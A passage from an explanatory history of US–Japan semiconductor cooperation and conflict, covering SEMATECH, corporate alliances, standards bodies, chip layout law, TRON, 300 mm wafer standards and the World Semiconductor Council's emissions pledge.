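Flamm and Wang later found serious errors in the study. It had mixed up its results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets, and 12 of its 71 companies were not directly involved in producing semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang reanalyzed the original data, the estimate that treated all companies equally fell from 1.04 percent of sales to 0.01 percent. An estimate that gave larger companies more weight stayed at 1.53 percent.

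Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. Members still spent less than other companies in the estimates that gave larger companies more weight. But a method based on year-to-year changes, which avoided a known bias in the original study, was too imprecise to show whether SEMATECH had any effect. Flamm and Wang also argued that sharing could raise total research spending, because two companies that split the cost of some early research might then find later projects worth doing. Research spending is therefore a poor measure of how much the members shared. A modest saving is plausible, but the figure of $300 million is not reliable.

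The members' behaviour is more convincing, because they paid more into SEMATECH after the federal money ended than they had before. Intel estimated that it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, for an investment of about $17 million a year. John Horrigan's doctoral research, which Flamm and Wang cite, examined how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Members that used chips in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly, while specialised chipmakers such as Intel gained little. There was also some evidence that companies outside the consortium benefited.

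### Alliances across the Pacific

While SEMATECH kept Japanese companies out, many of its members were making private agreements with them. According to the National Research Council, American and Japanese chip companies formed 124 alliances in 1987, up from very few per year before 1980. These alliances ranged from contracts to sell a partner's chips to jointly owned factories. In 1990, joint development projects made up nearly a quarter of the total, and joint ventures made up 14 percent. Agreements only to exchange technology or license patents were less common than the Council had expected.

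These agreements shared the rising cost of developing chips and building factories, and often brought together different strengths.

| Alliance | Start | What the American company supplied | What the Japanese company supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Microsystems and Fujitsu | 1984 | A new microprocessor design | Engineers and manufacturing, later sales in Asia |
| LSI Logic and Kawasaki Steel | 1985 | A process for making custom chips | An initial $175 million |
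| Motorola and Toshiba | 1986 | Microprocessor technology | DRAM technology and access to Japanese customers |
| Texas Instruments and Hitachi | 1989 | Designs for another type of memory chip, and joint work on 16-megabit DRAMs | Manufacturing technology, and joint work on the same DRAMs |

Sun first approached more than 20 American chipmakers, but none was willing or able to invest the $3 million to $4 million that its microprocessor needed. Sun was an unknown start-up, and companies such as Intel and Motorola preferred to sell it their own processors. Fujitsu agreed to make the chip, and within a few years Sun led the market for engineering workstations.

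The largest companies also found that a new generation of memory chips cost too much to develop alone. In 1992 IBM, Toshiba and the German company Siemens agreed to develop a 256-megabit DRAM together, at an expected cost of about $1 billion. IBM and Siemens had already planned to make 16-megabit chips together in France.

However, the National Research Council found that more technology went to Japan than came back, and feared that this would weaken America's ability to innovate. Most alliances paired a small American company with a large Japanese one. The American company needed money, a factory or customers in Japan, and often had only its technology to offer in return. Japanese companies were also better at learning from their partners. Large American companies usually had more to bargain with, and technology tended to move both ways in their alliances.

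Even those alliances worried Robert Reich. He attacked techno-nationalism in 1987, but a year earlier he and Eric Mankin had published an article called "Joint Ventures with Japan Give Away Our Future". Such fears had some basis, but a small company could protect itself if it had strong patents and negotiated well. The National Research Council gives the example of Power Integrations, a Californian company that had found a cheap way to make high-voltage chips. Matsushita agreed to manufacture them and paid to use the technology in its own products, while Power Integrations kept its patents and could still sell to other Japanese companies.

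### How Motorola and Toshiba traded technology for sales

Motorola had been trying to sell chips in Japan since 1962 and had already been through two joint ventures there. Toshiba was Japan's leading DRAM maker but was behind NEC and Fujitsu in microprocessors. In August 1986 Motorola announced that it would buy unpackaged DRAMs from Toshiba. The two companies then agreed to build a factory together in Sendai, in northern Japan.

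Motorola and Toshiba agreed that Toshiba would gain access to more of Motorola's microprocessor technology each time Motorola reached a set share of the Japanese market. Motorola first shared its 8-bit design. In 1988 it allowed Toshiba to make a much more advanced 32-bit processor, probably after Motorola had reached one of its targets. Under the contract, all of Motorola's chips counted towards its share, not just those from the joint factory. The governments' 20 percent target was much less precise.

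The arrangement gave Toshiba a reason to help its competitor sell, and Motorola could hold back its best technology until that help produced results. Motorola's chip sales in Japan rose from $113 million in 1986 to $273 million in 1988 and $497 million in 1991, according to figures it gave the National Research Council. Some of the early growth came from the stronger yen, which raised the dollar value of sales in Japan. Motorola also learned about DRAM production and used the knowledge in its other factories. Toshiba gained less than it had hoped because Intel's processors, not Motorola's, dominated personal computers.

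### Did the 1986 agreement produce these alliances?

Irwin conceded that the 1986 agreement "did spawn greater cooperation and joint ventures" between American and Japanese chipmakers, but he gave no figures. The number of new alliances peaked in 1986 and 1987, which fits his claim. But companies also looked for partners when business was bad, and the industry was then recovering from its worst recession. New kinds of custom chips gave companies another reason to cooperate. Sun's alliance with Fujitsu and LSI Logic's with Kawasaki Steel both began before the agreement.

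The evidence on whether politics shaped the alliance between Motorola and Toshiba is mixed. Their talks lasted more than a year, and they announced the first deal a month before the two governments signed their chip agreement. The National Research Council found that politics had no direct effect on the negotiations. But it also thought that Motorola owed much of its bargaining power to American pressure on Japan, and that the alliance let Toshiba show Washington it was trying to meet the 20 percent target. Irwin adds that Motorola avoided the dumping duties by assembling Toshiba's chips in Malaysia and importing them under its own name.

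The Council concluded that the agreement "probably" encouraged alliances by making trade policy more predictable and giving Japanese companies a reason to secure their place in the American market. Regular meetings between American sellers and Japanese buyers also built trust. But many in the Japanese industry resented alliances that they felt they had to form to avoid sanctions.

Some of these alliances involved little cooperation. In 1991 several groups of Japanese companies announced projects to develop chips for high-definition television, each with at least one American partner. The Japanese press reported that one of the American companies was not expected to contribute any technology. Its group had recruited it only because it needed an American name, perhaps at MITI's suggestion. Counting alliances therefore overstates how much technology the companies shared.

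Irwin's claim is partly right. The agreement probably led to more alliances and gave American companies better terms, but many of the companies would have cooperated without it.

Political conflict could also discourage alliances. In 1988, the year after the Toshiba Machine affair, the number of new alliances fell from 124 to 46. MITI officials had quietly advised Japanese companies to avoid foreign ventures that might attract criticism. Demand for chips had also recovered by then, so American companies needed partners less. But the number of new alliances rose again in 1989 while demand was still strong, which suggests that the recovery does not fully explain the drop. The drop may be the best evidence that a security dispute interrupted cooperation between companies not involved in it.

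### Stolen secrets and patent suits

Companies also acquired each other's technology without permission. In June 1982, American authorities charged employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric with conspiring to obtain stolen IBM secrets, after FBI agents posed as consultants who could supply them. Hitachi made computers that ran IBM's software, so it wanted to know about IBM's new machines as early as possible. Hitachi pleaded guilty the following year. It then settled a civil suit by agreeing, among other things, to let IBM inspect Hitachi's new products for five years.

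The inspections let IBM check for itself whether Hitachi had used its secrets, instead of relying on a promise. Hitachi accepted them because it had been caught and faced a lawsuit. Japanese chipmakers later opened their accounts under similar pressure, to avoid dumping duties.

Patent disputes often ended in licences. In the early 1980s Motorola let Hitachi make its 68000 series of microprocessors, but the two companies later sued each other for patent infringement. After a court found both at fault, they agreed to let each other use their patents. In 1986 Texas Instruments sued eight Japanese companies and Samsung over DRAM patents, and the Japanese companies settled by paying for licences. Three years after the suit, Hitachi, one of the eight, was developing 16-megabit DRAMs with Texas Instruments, and in 1991 the two companies announced plans to go on to 64-megabit chips.

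A licence lets a company use an invention, but the company may learn nothing new from it, because the patent has already made the invention public. In a joint project, engineers also learn things that no patent describes, such as how to reduce defects on a production line. Settling a lawsuit was therefore not the same as sharing technology, but it removed a threat that could have made a joint project impossible, and each side learned what the other's patents were worth.

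### How rivals pooled their sales figures

Sales figures were easier to share than technology, as long as no company could see what a particular competitor had sold. In the early 1980s, officials agreed through the Work Group on High Technology Industries to collect data on Japanese chip shipments. The industry's own system, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, grew out of the SIA's statistical programme and came to include American, Japanese and European companies.

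The programme's members report their monthly sales by type of chip and by region. The programme adds these together and gives members only the totals. A company can then see whether its sales fell because the whole market shrank or because it lost customers to competitors, without learning which competitor gained them. Every member, including the market leader, benefits from better totals.

Sales totals hide each company's sales only if enough companies contribute. If two companies together sold $100 million of a chip, the one that sold $60 million could subtract its own sales and learn that the other sold $40 million. With five companies, it would learn only that the other four sold $40 million together. Chip categories must therefore be broad enough to hide each company's sales but narrow enough to be useful.

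SEMATECH's members used a different method to compare more sensitive information. According to CSIS, they pooled about 50 measures of manufacturing performance without company names, so each company could recognise only its own figures. One member discovered that it was paying more for electricity than any other and used the data to negotiate a lower price. Others learned that they were behind their competitors. This method shows the whole range of results, which a total would hide, but a company with very unusual figures might still be easy to identify.

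Neither method could have settled the disputes over the 1986 agreement, which were about what to count as a foreign sale and what each company's chips cost to make.

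## What happened to joint technical standards?

Chipmakers that hid their sales figures and production methods from one another still had to agree on the size of a silicon wafer, the thin disc on which they make many chips at once. A chip plant buys wafers from one company and machines from many others, and in the early 1970s these often did not fit together. When SEMI, the trade association of the industry's suppliers, held its first standards meeting in 1973, there were more than 2,000 wafer specifications. By the mid-1970s, over 80 percent of wafers followed the new common specification.

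SEMI began in California in 1970 and later standardised much of what goes into a chip plant. In 1980, for example, it published a standard for how machines exchange messages with the plant's computer. *More Asian participation needed to develop global SEMI standards* (Brown and Bullis, 1998) describes how volunteers from suppliers and chipmakers draft a standard and send it to members around the world for a vote. It passes only if enough members reply, enough of them approve and few enough reject it, and even then nobody has to follow it.

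Two other bodies set standards for the chips themselves. JEDEC, an American council that grew out of the Electronic Industries Association, set the dimensions of chip packages, the cases that protect chips and connect them to a circuit board. It also set standards for memory chips and, in the late 1980s, for memory modules, the small plug-in boards that add memory to a personal computer. In Japan, the EIAJ had its own committee on package dimensions.

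Joint technical standards had made the DRAM price war fiercer, so an American company that wanted to keep Japanese rivals out had a reason to abandon those standards.

### Did the committees keep meeting?

The committees kept meeting, and some of their closest joint work began during the dispute. Around 1985, engineers from Hitachi and Sharp led an effort in Japan to standardise the quad flat package, a flat case with pins along all four sides. Engineers from foreign chipmakers also took part. The group fixed the size of the case and varied the spacing between the pins, and it used metric units for all dimensions instead of following the American military standard.

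The Japanese then wanted American manufacturers to adopt the same package. JEDEC's packaging committee and its Japanese counterpart formed a joint committee, which first met in Honolulu in March 1988, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The first Japan&U.S. Semiconductor Package Joint Committee in Hawaii* (2019). The Toshiba Machine convictions and the GATT ruling on Japan's export monitoring came that same month, and some of the 1987 tariffs were still in force. The committee met in Tokyo the following year, and the two countries continued to alternate as host.

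JEDEC writes in its history that its committees "diligently kept pace" with the technology despite the trade disputes. Its memory and packaging committees drew more than 100 people to their meetings, and their membership became more international as chip assembly moved to Asia. JEDEC is unlikely to advertise its failures, so the meetings with the Japanese, which have known dates, are better evidence than its praise for itself.

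SEMI also founded a Japanese branch in 1985 and extended its standards programme to Japan and Europe the same year. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Launch of SEMI* (2022) links the new branch to the growing trade friction and describes meetings at which Japanese and American companies looked for ways to work together. The trade dispute may well have prompted those meetings, but it explains the standards programme less well, because SEMI had held trade shows in Japan since 1977 and was expanding in Europe at the same time.

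The committees probably survived because both sides needed them. American computer makers now depended on Japanese DRAMs that fitted their boards, and Japanese producers wanted to keep selling to the largest computer companies in the world.

### Laws to protect chip layouts

Engineers could agree on the size of a chip package among themselves, but only governments could stop one company from copying another's chip. A chipmaker prints its circuits onto a wafer through patterned masks, and a competitor can read the patterns off the finished chip. American law at the time gave little protection, as Goldberg (1993) explains in *Semiconductor Chip Protection as a Case Study*. Most layouts were not original enough for a patent, and copyright did not normally cover the design of a useful object.

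In the late 1970s, American chipmakers began pressing Congress to protect their chip layouts from copying. The first bills would have extended copyright to layouts, but in 1984 Congress instead created a new kind of right. It protected a layout for ten years but let competitors study the layout and use what they learned in original layouts of their own.

This choice made protection abroad harder. Existing treaties covered copyright but not the new right Congress had invented, so Congress relied on reciprocity. The president could extend protection to foreigners if their country gave American layouts equivalent treatment. A late amendment also let the Commerce Secretary grant temporary protection to companies from countries making "good faith efforts and reasonable progress" towards a law or treaty of their own, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Title 17*. Senator Patrick Leahy, who helped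 write the act, told a hearing that he and his colleagues had "drafted the law so that it would become the worldwide standard", as recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987).

Japan passed its own law in 1985. It had good reason to hurry because Japanese companies sold many chips in the United States and did not want competitors there to copy them freely. Japanese industry had followed the American bill closely. The EIAJ's lawyer wrote to the Senate Subcommittee on Patents, Copyrights and Trademarks in May 1983, and Sony's Akio Morita, who was also president of the EIAJ, wrote to the chairmen of two congressional subcommittees in July 1984.

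Japanese chipmakers had valuable layouts, so some of them might have wanted a law anyway. But Japan acted within about a year of an American statute that Congress had passed largely at the request of American chipmakers, and Japan's incentive was access to protection. Techno-nationalism more plausibly sped up this standard than any other discussed here.

Reciprocity was less successful as a permanent system. By 1993 no president had extended full protection to any country. Foreign companies still relied on the temporary orders, and Congress had to renew the power to issue them, as it did in the Semiconductor International Protection Extension Act of 1991. A treaty opened for signature in Washington in 1989 could have replaced these orders, but developing countries had strongly influenced the text, which protected layouts for only eight years and gave governments broad powers to make owners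 license them.

The United States and Japan both stayed out of the treaty, as did the European Community. The first eight countries to sign included Egypt, India and China, but no major chip producer. On this question, the two rivals therefore had more in common with each other than with countries that mostly bought chips. A later world trade agreement, which took effect in 1995, adopted most of the treaty's terms and required at least ten years' protection.

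Goldberg doubted that the American act protected much. Chip designers had brought few lawsuits under it, which many people in the industry blamed on its exception for studying a competitor's layout. By the early 1990s, a specialist company would take a chip apart and map its layers for $10,000 to $30,000, and software could help turn the result into a slightly different design. The small number of lawsuits could also mean that the act had deterred copying, but that is less likely given how cheaply Goldberg says a company could get around it.

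### TRON and the school computers

American officials encouraged Japan to adopt US rules on chip layouts but tried to stop it from adopting its own computer standard, TRON (The Real-time Operating system Nucleus). TRON was an operating system design from the University of Tokyo that companies from any country could license.

Japan's Centre for Educational Computing decided that schools would use BTRON, the version of TRON for personal computers, from 1989. Tech Monitor reported that 11 of the 12 companies involved supported the choice. NEC objected, preferring its own version of MS-DOS, the operating system made by the American company Microsoft. The schools were expected to need 700,000 computers.

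Michael Smith, the deputy US Trade Representative who had earlier opposed Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild, wrote to MITI to protest Matsushita's exclusive contract to supply the operating system. Education Week's *Japan's Decision on Computers For Schools Miffs Administration* (1988) reported that the administration apparently saw BTRON as a possible challenge to American dominance in operating systems. A MITI official replied that Japanese subsidiaries of American companies planned to use TRON in their own bids. IBM Japan and Nippon Unisys were both building prototypes. Tech Monitor wrote that the complaint looked "suspiciously like" a demand for an American monopoly.

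The Americans had a better case on software. A school that bought BTRON machines would have little use for MS-DOS programs, so American software companies stood to lose a large market unless they rewrote their products. But NEC stood to lose just as much, so it is hard to see the plan as discrimination against foreigners. American officials were also inconsistent about NEC. According to Tech Monitor, the Commerce Department attacked the use of TRON in schools but also seemed to regard NEC's dominance of the Japanese market as a trade barrier, even though NEC's machines ran MS-DOS.

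In 1989 Carla Hills, the US Trade Representative, cited Japan's support for TRON in a report on trade barriers, as Tech Monitor noted. Tech Monitor called the American campaign "a serious blow" to TRON. Matsushita dropped its plans to sell a BTRON personal computer, saying it feared a US boycott of its products. The fear was understandable so soon after the Toshiba Machine affair.

But BTRON also faced a strong competitor at home, NEC. West and Dedrick (1996), in *Competing through Standards*, found that computers built to NEC's design held more than 60 percent of the Japanese market for over a decade, while each rival design had less than 10 percent. Customers bought NEC machines because they had the most software, and software companies wrote for NEC machines because they had the most customers. Several companies working together had already failed to break this cycle. A new version of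 MS-DOS from IBM Japan finally broke it in the 1990s.

A large order from schools might have helped BTRON, because it would have created demand for BTRON software whatever other customers preferred. American pressure was probably the main reason the plan for schools failed when it did. Matsushita, which was supposed to supply the operating system, said it withdrew from the personal computer market because of the threat of a boycott. NEC's opposition had already weakened the plan. Outside schools, BTRON would probably have struggled against NEC even without American pressure.

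TRON is therefore the clearest case of techno-nationalism blocking a standard, but the two countries hadn't written it together. It was a Japanese standard that American companies were prepared to use. The Japanese side showed some nationalism too, since TRON's designers had meant it to meet specifically Japanese needs.

### The move to larger wafers

By the mid-1990s chipmakers were planning to replace their 200 mm wafers with 300 mm ones, which have 2.25 times the area. They expected the change to cut the cost of making chips by 20 to 30 percent, but it also required new machines and more automated plants. In *The I300I/J300 Joint Guidance Agreement*, SEMI president Myers (1997) put the cost to suppliers at more than $14 billion.

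Until then, one company had led each change of wafer size. Intel paid for much of the work on 150 mm wafers, and IBM for much of the work on 200 mm. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that both companies later said getting the new machines first had not been worth the expense. These changes had also produced incompatible machines. For 200 mm wafers alone, the industry used ten different systems of carriers, the containers that hold wafers as they move around a plant.

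This time the chipmakers wanted to agree on standards before they bought the machines, but they organised along national lines. Five Japanese industry bodies formed J300 in 1994 to work on standards. SEMATECH set up the International 300mm Initiative (I300I) in late 1995, and Japanese companies founded Selete a few months later to test equipment.

| | I300I | Selete |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | 13 companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan | 10 Japanese companies |
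| Average yearly budget | $24 million | $56 million |
| Where it mainly tested machines | At the suppliers' own sites | In a central laboratory in Yokohama |
| Who would own new inventions | The suppliers | Selete, often jointly with the suppliers |

William Spencer of SEMATECH said that I300I had invited every chipmaker in the world and the Japanese had declined, according to the National Academies' *R&D in the Framework of the New Transatlantic Agenda*. Ham and colleagues suspected that Japanese membership would have been "politically infeasible" in any case, because SEMATECH's original purpose was to help American companies compete with Japanese ones. Even without Japanese members, some people in Washington worried that foreigners would benefit from research that American taxpayers had funded. SEMATECH later required foreign members of its international branch to get written permission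 before using unpublished data from its federally funded years.

For a time it looked as if the two groups would write two sets of standards as well. Equipment makers dreaded this because they would have had to design each machine twice. The groups avoided it when J300 informally agreed to work through SEMI's committees, according to Semiconductor Digest's *300-mm is hot at Tokyo Semicon; Semi standards will play in Japan* (1997). SEMI's chairman pointed out that it was an international body, not an American one. This was easier to believe because SEMI had been running a standards programme in Japan since 1985, through the worst years of the dispute.

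In July 1997 I300I and J300, which together represented 23 chip companies, published 33 pages of joint guidance. Semiconductor Digest's *One book for 300 mm* (1997) reports that the guidance cut the number of carrier types from four to two. Each carrier would hold 13 or 25 wafers, 10 mm apart, and every machine would have a standard loading port. Carriers of the same type had to be interchangeable across manufacturers. SEMI's committees would then turn the guidance into formal standards.

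The two sides still differed over the shape of a wafer's edge and how to mark it with a laser. The guidance gave two temperature ranges for the rooms where chips are made, 21–24°C in general and 22–24°C for the Japanese group.

The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *300mm Standardization Activities* partly credits the World Semiconductor Council, which first met in 1997 and approved exchanges of information between the groups. But by July the groups had already been working together for about a year, so the council was supporting cooperation that had begun without it.

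The chipmakers agreed on standards fairly easily because the standards covered the machines they bought, not the chips they sold. Interchangeable machines let them choose between suppliers. They also spent very little on developing the machines, since suppliers paid almost the entire cost, according to Semiconductor Digest's *I300I guides 300 mm transition*. Sharing test results was harder, partly because I300I and Selete tested machines differently.

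A common plan also carried a risk for suppliers. The chip market slumped in 1997, and chipmakers postponed their new plants by several years. Suppliers that had spent $25 million or more on each machine to meet the original timetable were worse off than those that had ignored it. Chip production on 300 mm wafers began in 2001, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *300mm wafer process start*.

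The 1980s rivalry had mostly eased by the time the groups issued their guidance. The American industry had recovered, and SEMATECH no longer received federal money. Nationalism still kept Japanese companies in a separate consortium, but they used the same wafer carriers as their foreign competitors.

### The roadmap becomes international

American chipmakers had been planning for 300 mm wafers partly through the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which the SIA first produced in 1992. It forecast what chips and chipmaking machines would need to do, up to 15 years ahead, for progress to continue at its usual rate. The 1992 edition projected that the smallest features on a chip would shrink from 0.5 micrometres that year to 0.1 in 2007, according to the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps*. The roadmap set goals and dates but left companies to find their own solutions.

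The roadmap helped companies agree on when they would need a technical standard, though it was not one itself. The 1994 edition, for example, warned that the industry had to choose a single wafer size to follow 200 mm or waste money on machines for sizes nobody used.

At a World Semiconductor Council meeting in April 1998, the SIA invited the industry associations of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help write the roadmap, according to the international version, the ITRS. The associations first revised the tables in the 1997 American edition, then wrote the 1999 edition together. The EIAJ, which had fought the SIA's trade petition in 1985, represented Japan.

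The companies had a technical reason to pool their knowledge. Burggraaf (2000) noted that the 1999 edition showed a "wall" for conventional chip technology once features shrank below 100 nanometres, a point projected for 2005. No country's industry could be confident of getting past it alone.

In a discussion of the 300 mm project, published by the National Academies, Kenneth Flamm said that working together could advance a technology faster for everyone, but only if a country gave up the idea of controlling it for national advantage. In 1992, while the SIA was still pressing Japan to meet the 20 percent target, it kept the roadmap national. It accepted that trade-off in 1998, when its members no longer feared losing the industry to Japan.

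## How did the trade dispute produce a council that cut emissions?

Japan proposed the World Semiconductor Council in 1996, during the last round of the trade dispute, as an alternative to renewing the chip agreement. The SIA resisted the idea, but two years later it invited its foreign counterparts to share the roadmap at a council meeting. In 1999 the council's members promised to cut their emissions of perfluorocarbons, which are among the strongest greenhouse gases known.

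### The settlement of 1996

The 1991 agreement was due to expire on 31 July 1996. By then foreign companies had about 30 percent of the Japanese market. *Bilateral Japan-US Relationship in the 1980s* (Nurcan, 2022) reports that the American side still expected a renewal, but Japan refused to discuss one. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *International Economic Review* (1996) explains that Japan wanted private industry to lead any new arrangement. Japan particularly disliked the rule requiring its companies to produce cost and price data within 14 days. The US government feared that foreign sales would fall if the two governments withdrew.

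This time the EIAJ and the SIA negotiated with each other while their governments held parallel talks. Tsugio Makimoto of Hitachi, who led the Japanese industry team in the final rounds, describes the talks in his memoir *日米半導体協定の終結交渉* ("Negotiating the End of the Japan–US Semiconductor Agreement"). The first meeting, in February, was friendly. The second, in April, nearly broke down because the Americans insisted that governments keep some role in monitoring market shares and preventing dumping. In June the Japanese proposed a "World Semiconductor Council" with members from several countries. The SIA wanted a two-member council and argued that a larger body would never decide anything.

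The teams argued for ten hours in Vancouver on 20 July and returned there on 29 July. As midnight approached on the 31st, someone suggested stopping the clock so the talks could continue. The teams agreed on 2 August.

| | What Japan wanted | What the United States wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | None | Enough to protect foreign sales and prevent dumping | Consultations at least once a year |
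| Market data | No official monitoring of the foreign share | Continued monitoring by governments | The industries collect data and report to governments |
| Members | Several countries | Japan and the United States | Open to others that give up chip tariffs |
| Name | World Semiconductor Council | Semiconductor Council | The first in Japanese, the second in English |

Both governments claimed success. In *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Agreement*, Clinton (1996) said the deal achieved American goals of "transparency and monitoring", while Japanese officials stressed how little the governments would do. Some observers pointed out that the governments could review the figures but had no power under the agreement to act on them. The August text also dropped the 14-day rule, though the two industries agreed on a version of it in December.

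Nurcan argues that Japan had learned in 1986 and 1991 how weak it was when it faced the United States alone, and wanted other chip producers in the talks to counterbalance the Americans. By 1996 the Cold War was over, American chipmakers had regained the lead and Japanese companies wanted less direction from MITI, so Japan was in a better position to insist. Makimoto's account fits this argument, since it describes the SIA fighting hard to keep the talks between the two countries. Having been left out of the chip deals for a decade, the European Union was also encouraging Japan not to renew, European Voice (1996) reported a week before the deadline. The dispute therefore produced the council mainly because Japan was looking for a way out of the dispute.

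### Who could join

The council's members are industry associations, not companies or governments. Their executives meet once a year and send recommendations to their governments. An association can join only if its government has abolished tariffs on chips or promised to do so quickly, so an industry that wanted to join had to persuade its own government first. The European Union was uneasy about this condition. MITI had also proposed a separate forum for governments, which any chip-producing country could attend without conditions.

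Associations from Europe and South Korea came to the first meeting, in Hawaii on 11 April 1997. Makimoto writes that the Americans then accepted the word "World" in the council's name. The two sides still disagreed over how to count foreign chips. A month before the meeting, an EIAJ spokesman had said that the Americans might bring up the foreign share again, according to The Japan Times' *Japanese, U.S. chip makers set date on private-sector talks* (1997). If they did, Japan would demand that chips be counted by where they were made, not by the supplier's nationality.

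In Hawaii, the council received figures on foreign market shares and passed them on to governments. But its joint statement, which appears in Semiconductor Digest's *Semiconductor Council promotes cooperation on trade* (1997), also covered wafer standards, fraudulently relabelled chips and greenhouse gases. Foreign companies held well over 20 percent of the Japanese market, so the executives had time for other subjects.

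In June 1999 the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Commission set up the present forum for governments, the Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS). It meets at least once a year to discuss the council's recommendations, according to USTR's *Semiconductors*. Taiwan and China later joined as the fifth and sixth parties. Taiwan's industry was already part of the council's emissions pledge in April 1999, and China's association joined the council in 2006. Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei", and the word "authorities" in the forum's name avoids the question of whether Taiwan has its own government. These terms probably made it easier for China to join.

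### Why the chipmakers chose greenhouse gases

Chip plants use perfluorocarbons and similar gases, together known as PFCs, to etch circuit patterns and to clean the chambers where thin films are deposited on wafers. Some of the gas passes through the machine unused and escapes. In 2006 the chip industry produced only about 0.03 percent of the European Union's greenhouse gas emissions. But a tonne of PFCs warms the climate as much as thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide, and chip production was growing fast.

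Slides from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2002) describe the council's mission as lowering trade barriers through cooperative programmes, and PFCs as "uniquely appropriate" for one. The slides don't explain why, but the reasons are easy to guess. Chip companies didn't compete for customers on PFC emissions, and they bought machines and gases from many of the same suppliers, whom they could pressure jointly. A common goal also reassured each company that its competitors would bear similar costs.

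National efforts to cut emissions came before the council's. The EPA formed a partnership with American chipmakers in 1996, and by April 1997 the American and Japanese industries each had a voluntary plan. The council turned these plans into a single goal for most of the world's producers. In April 1999 it announced that its members would cut their total emissions to at least 10 percent below a baseline by the end of 2010.

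The baseline year was 1995 for the United States, Europe and Japan. South Korea used 1997, and Taiwan used the average of 1997 and 1999. EPA's *International Activities* says that companies in those two places had used "negligible amounts" of PFCs in 1995. That seems too strong, because in a model developed for the agency, South Korea and Taiwan together account for about a tenth of the world's chip emissions that year. But both industries were growing quickly, and in the same model Taiwan's emissions more than triple between 1995 and 2000 without controls. A later baseline allowed the newer producers to emit more, and they might not have joined without it.

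### How companies estimated their emissions

A company could estimate its emissions without measuring the gas leaving every chimney. It started with the amount of gas it used, subtracted what its machines consumed and the waste gas its abatement equipment destroyed, and multiplied the remainder by the gas's warming effect relative to carbon dioxide.

Suppose a plant uses 1,000 kg of a gas that is 10,000 times as powerful as carbon dioxide. If its machines consume 40 percent, 600 kg is left. If half of that passes through equipment that destroys 90 percent of what it receives, the equipment removes 270 kg and 330 kg escapes. The plant reports the equivalent of 3,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. (This leaves out other PFCs that can form inside the machine.)

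The amount of gas bought is easy to confirm from invoices, but the percentages are harder to check. If the abatement equipment in this example destroyed only 70 percent, the plant would emit 390 kg, or 18 percent more than it reported. The council's environmental task force therefore had to agree on common methods of measurement so that the associations' totals could be compared.

The goal applied to each association as a whole, not to individual companies. JEITA, the Japanese association that succeeded the EIAJ, reports that the council adds up the emissions of all the companies in its member associations and publishes the total. Combining the figures kept each company's production secret, as the industry's pooled sales figures did, but it also prevented companies from seeing whether a particular rival had done its share.

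The checks on these figures came mostly from inside each country. The council's 2026 statement describes its data collection in some detail but mentions no outside inspectors. In the United States, the EPA worked with the companies throughout the pledge, and EPA's *Semiconductor Industry* describes a later system for tracking emissions from individual plants. In 2014, however, the council had to correct published figures because one region found that it had submitted wrong data, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *GAMS Outcomes* (2014). It is reassuring that the region admitted the error, but nobody else seems to have caught it before publication.

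### The result, and what would have happened anyway

By 2010 the members had cut their emissions by 32 percent, more than three times the goal, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Industry exceeds emissions targets*. The economist Masayo Wakabayashi, in *半導体産業によるPFC排出削減の自主的取り組み* ("The Semiconductor Industry's Voluntary Efforts to Reduce PFC Emissions"), gives cuts of 35 percent for the United States, 41 percent for Europe and 50.6 percent for Japan. If those figures are right, the other members must have cut less. The companies used less gas, switched to gases that broke down more easily, and installed abatement equipment. Wakabayashi, who interviewed people in the industry, stresses that these measures were costly and that companies paid for them though no law required it.

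The cut looks even larger compared with what emissions might have been without controls. Bartos, Lieberman and Burton modelled that case in *Estimating the Impact of Migration to Asian Foundry Production*, a paper written for the EPA in about 2004. The table gives their results in million tonnes of carbon equivalent, for the council's membership before China joined.

| | 1995 | 2010, base case | 2010, faster growth in China |
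|---|---|---|---|
| Council members | 6.34 | 27.95 | 24.93 |
| China | 0.10 | 2.32 | 5.13 |
| Other non-members | 0.68 | 4.24 | 4.45 |
| World | 7.12 | 34.51 | 34.51 |

In the base case, members had to prevent about 80 percent of their expected emissions to end up 10 percent below the baseline. The expected emissions are what members would have emitted if nobody had acted. That was unlikely, because American and Japanese companies had plans to cut emissions before the council adopted its goal, and some of the measures also made production more efficient. The forecast also assumed steady growth and could not allow for the recession of 2008–09. Wakabayashi notes that the European figures do not show how much production changed, so they can't isolate the effect of the companies' measures.

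Governments might also have acted if the industry had not. When the European Union regulated this family of gases, it left chipmakers out, and Wakabayashi thinks the pledge was the reason. The companies therefore had a selfish motive to keep the pledge. EU rules might have achieved as much in Europe, but they would not have applied in South Korea or Taiwan. The pledge probably made the most difference where regulation was least likely, although the published figures are too limited to prove it.

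### Production outside the council

Bartos and colleagues worried instead that production was moving to countries outside the agreement. In their model, non-members' share of world emissions rose from 11 percent in 1995 to between 19 and 28 percent in 2010. A member country could then meet its goal partly by losing factories. The United States would have to prevent 8.8 million tonnes of emissions in 2010 if it kept its 2000 share of world production, but only 4.4 million in the case with faster growth in China.

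The members could not make up for this alone. To hold world emissions to the level they had promised for their own, they would have had to prevent 28.8 million tonnes in the base case, more than they were expected to emit. Bartos and colleagues concluded that China had to take part, but that nobody could expect it to return to its emissions level of 1995, when it had hardly any chip industry. They suggested a later base year.

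China was still negotiating a goal after it joined the council in 2006, and it took part in the joint effort only after 2010. By then Japan had nearly reached the limit of what it could cut, so another absolute target suited neither country. In May 2011 the council agreed that members would use the best available practices in all new plants. Semiconductor Digest's *Etch abatement needed to meet WSC goals* reports that the council expected this to reduce emissions per square centimetre of wafer by 30 percent by 2020. Members also began reporting on their plants outside the council's regions, which closed part of the gap that Bartos and colleagues had found.

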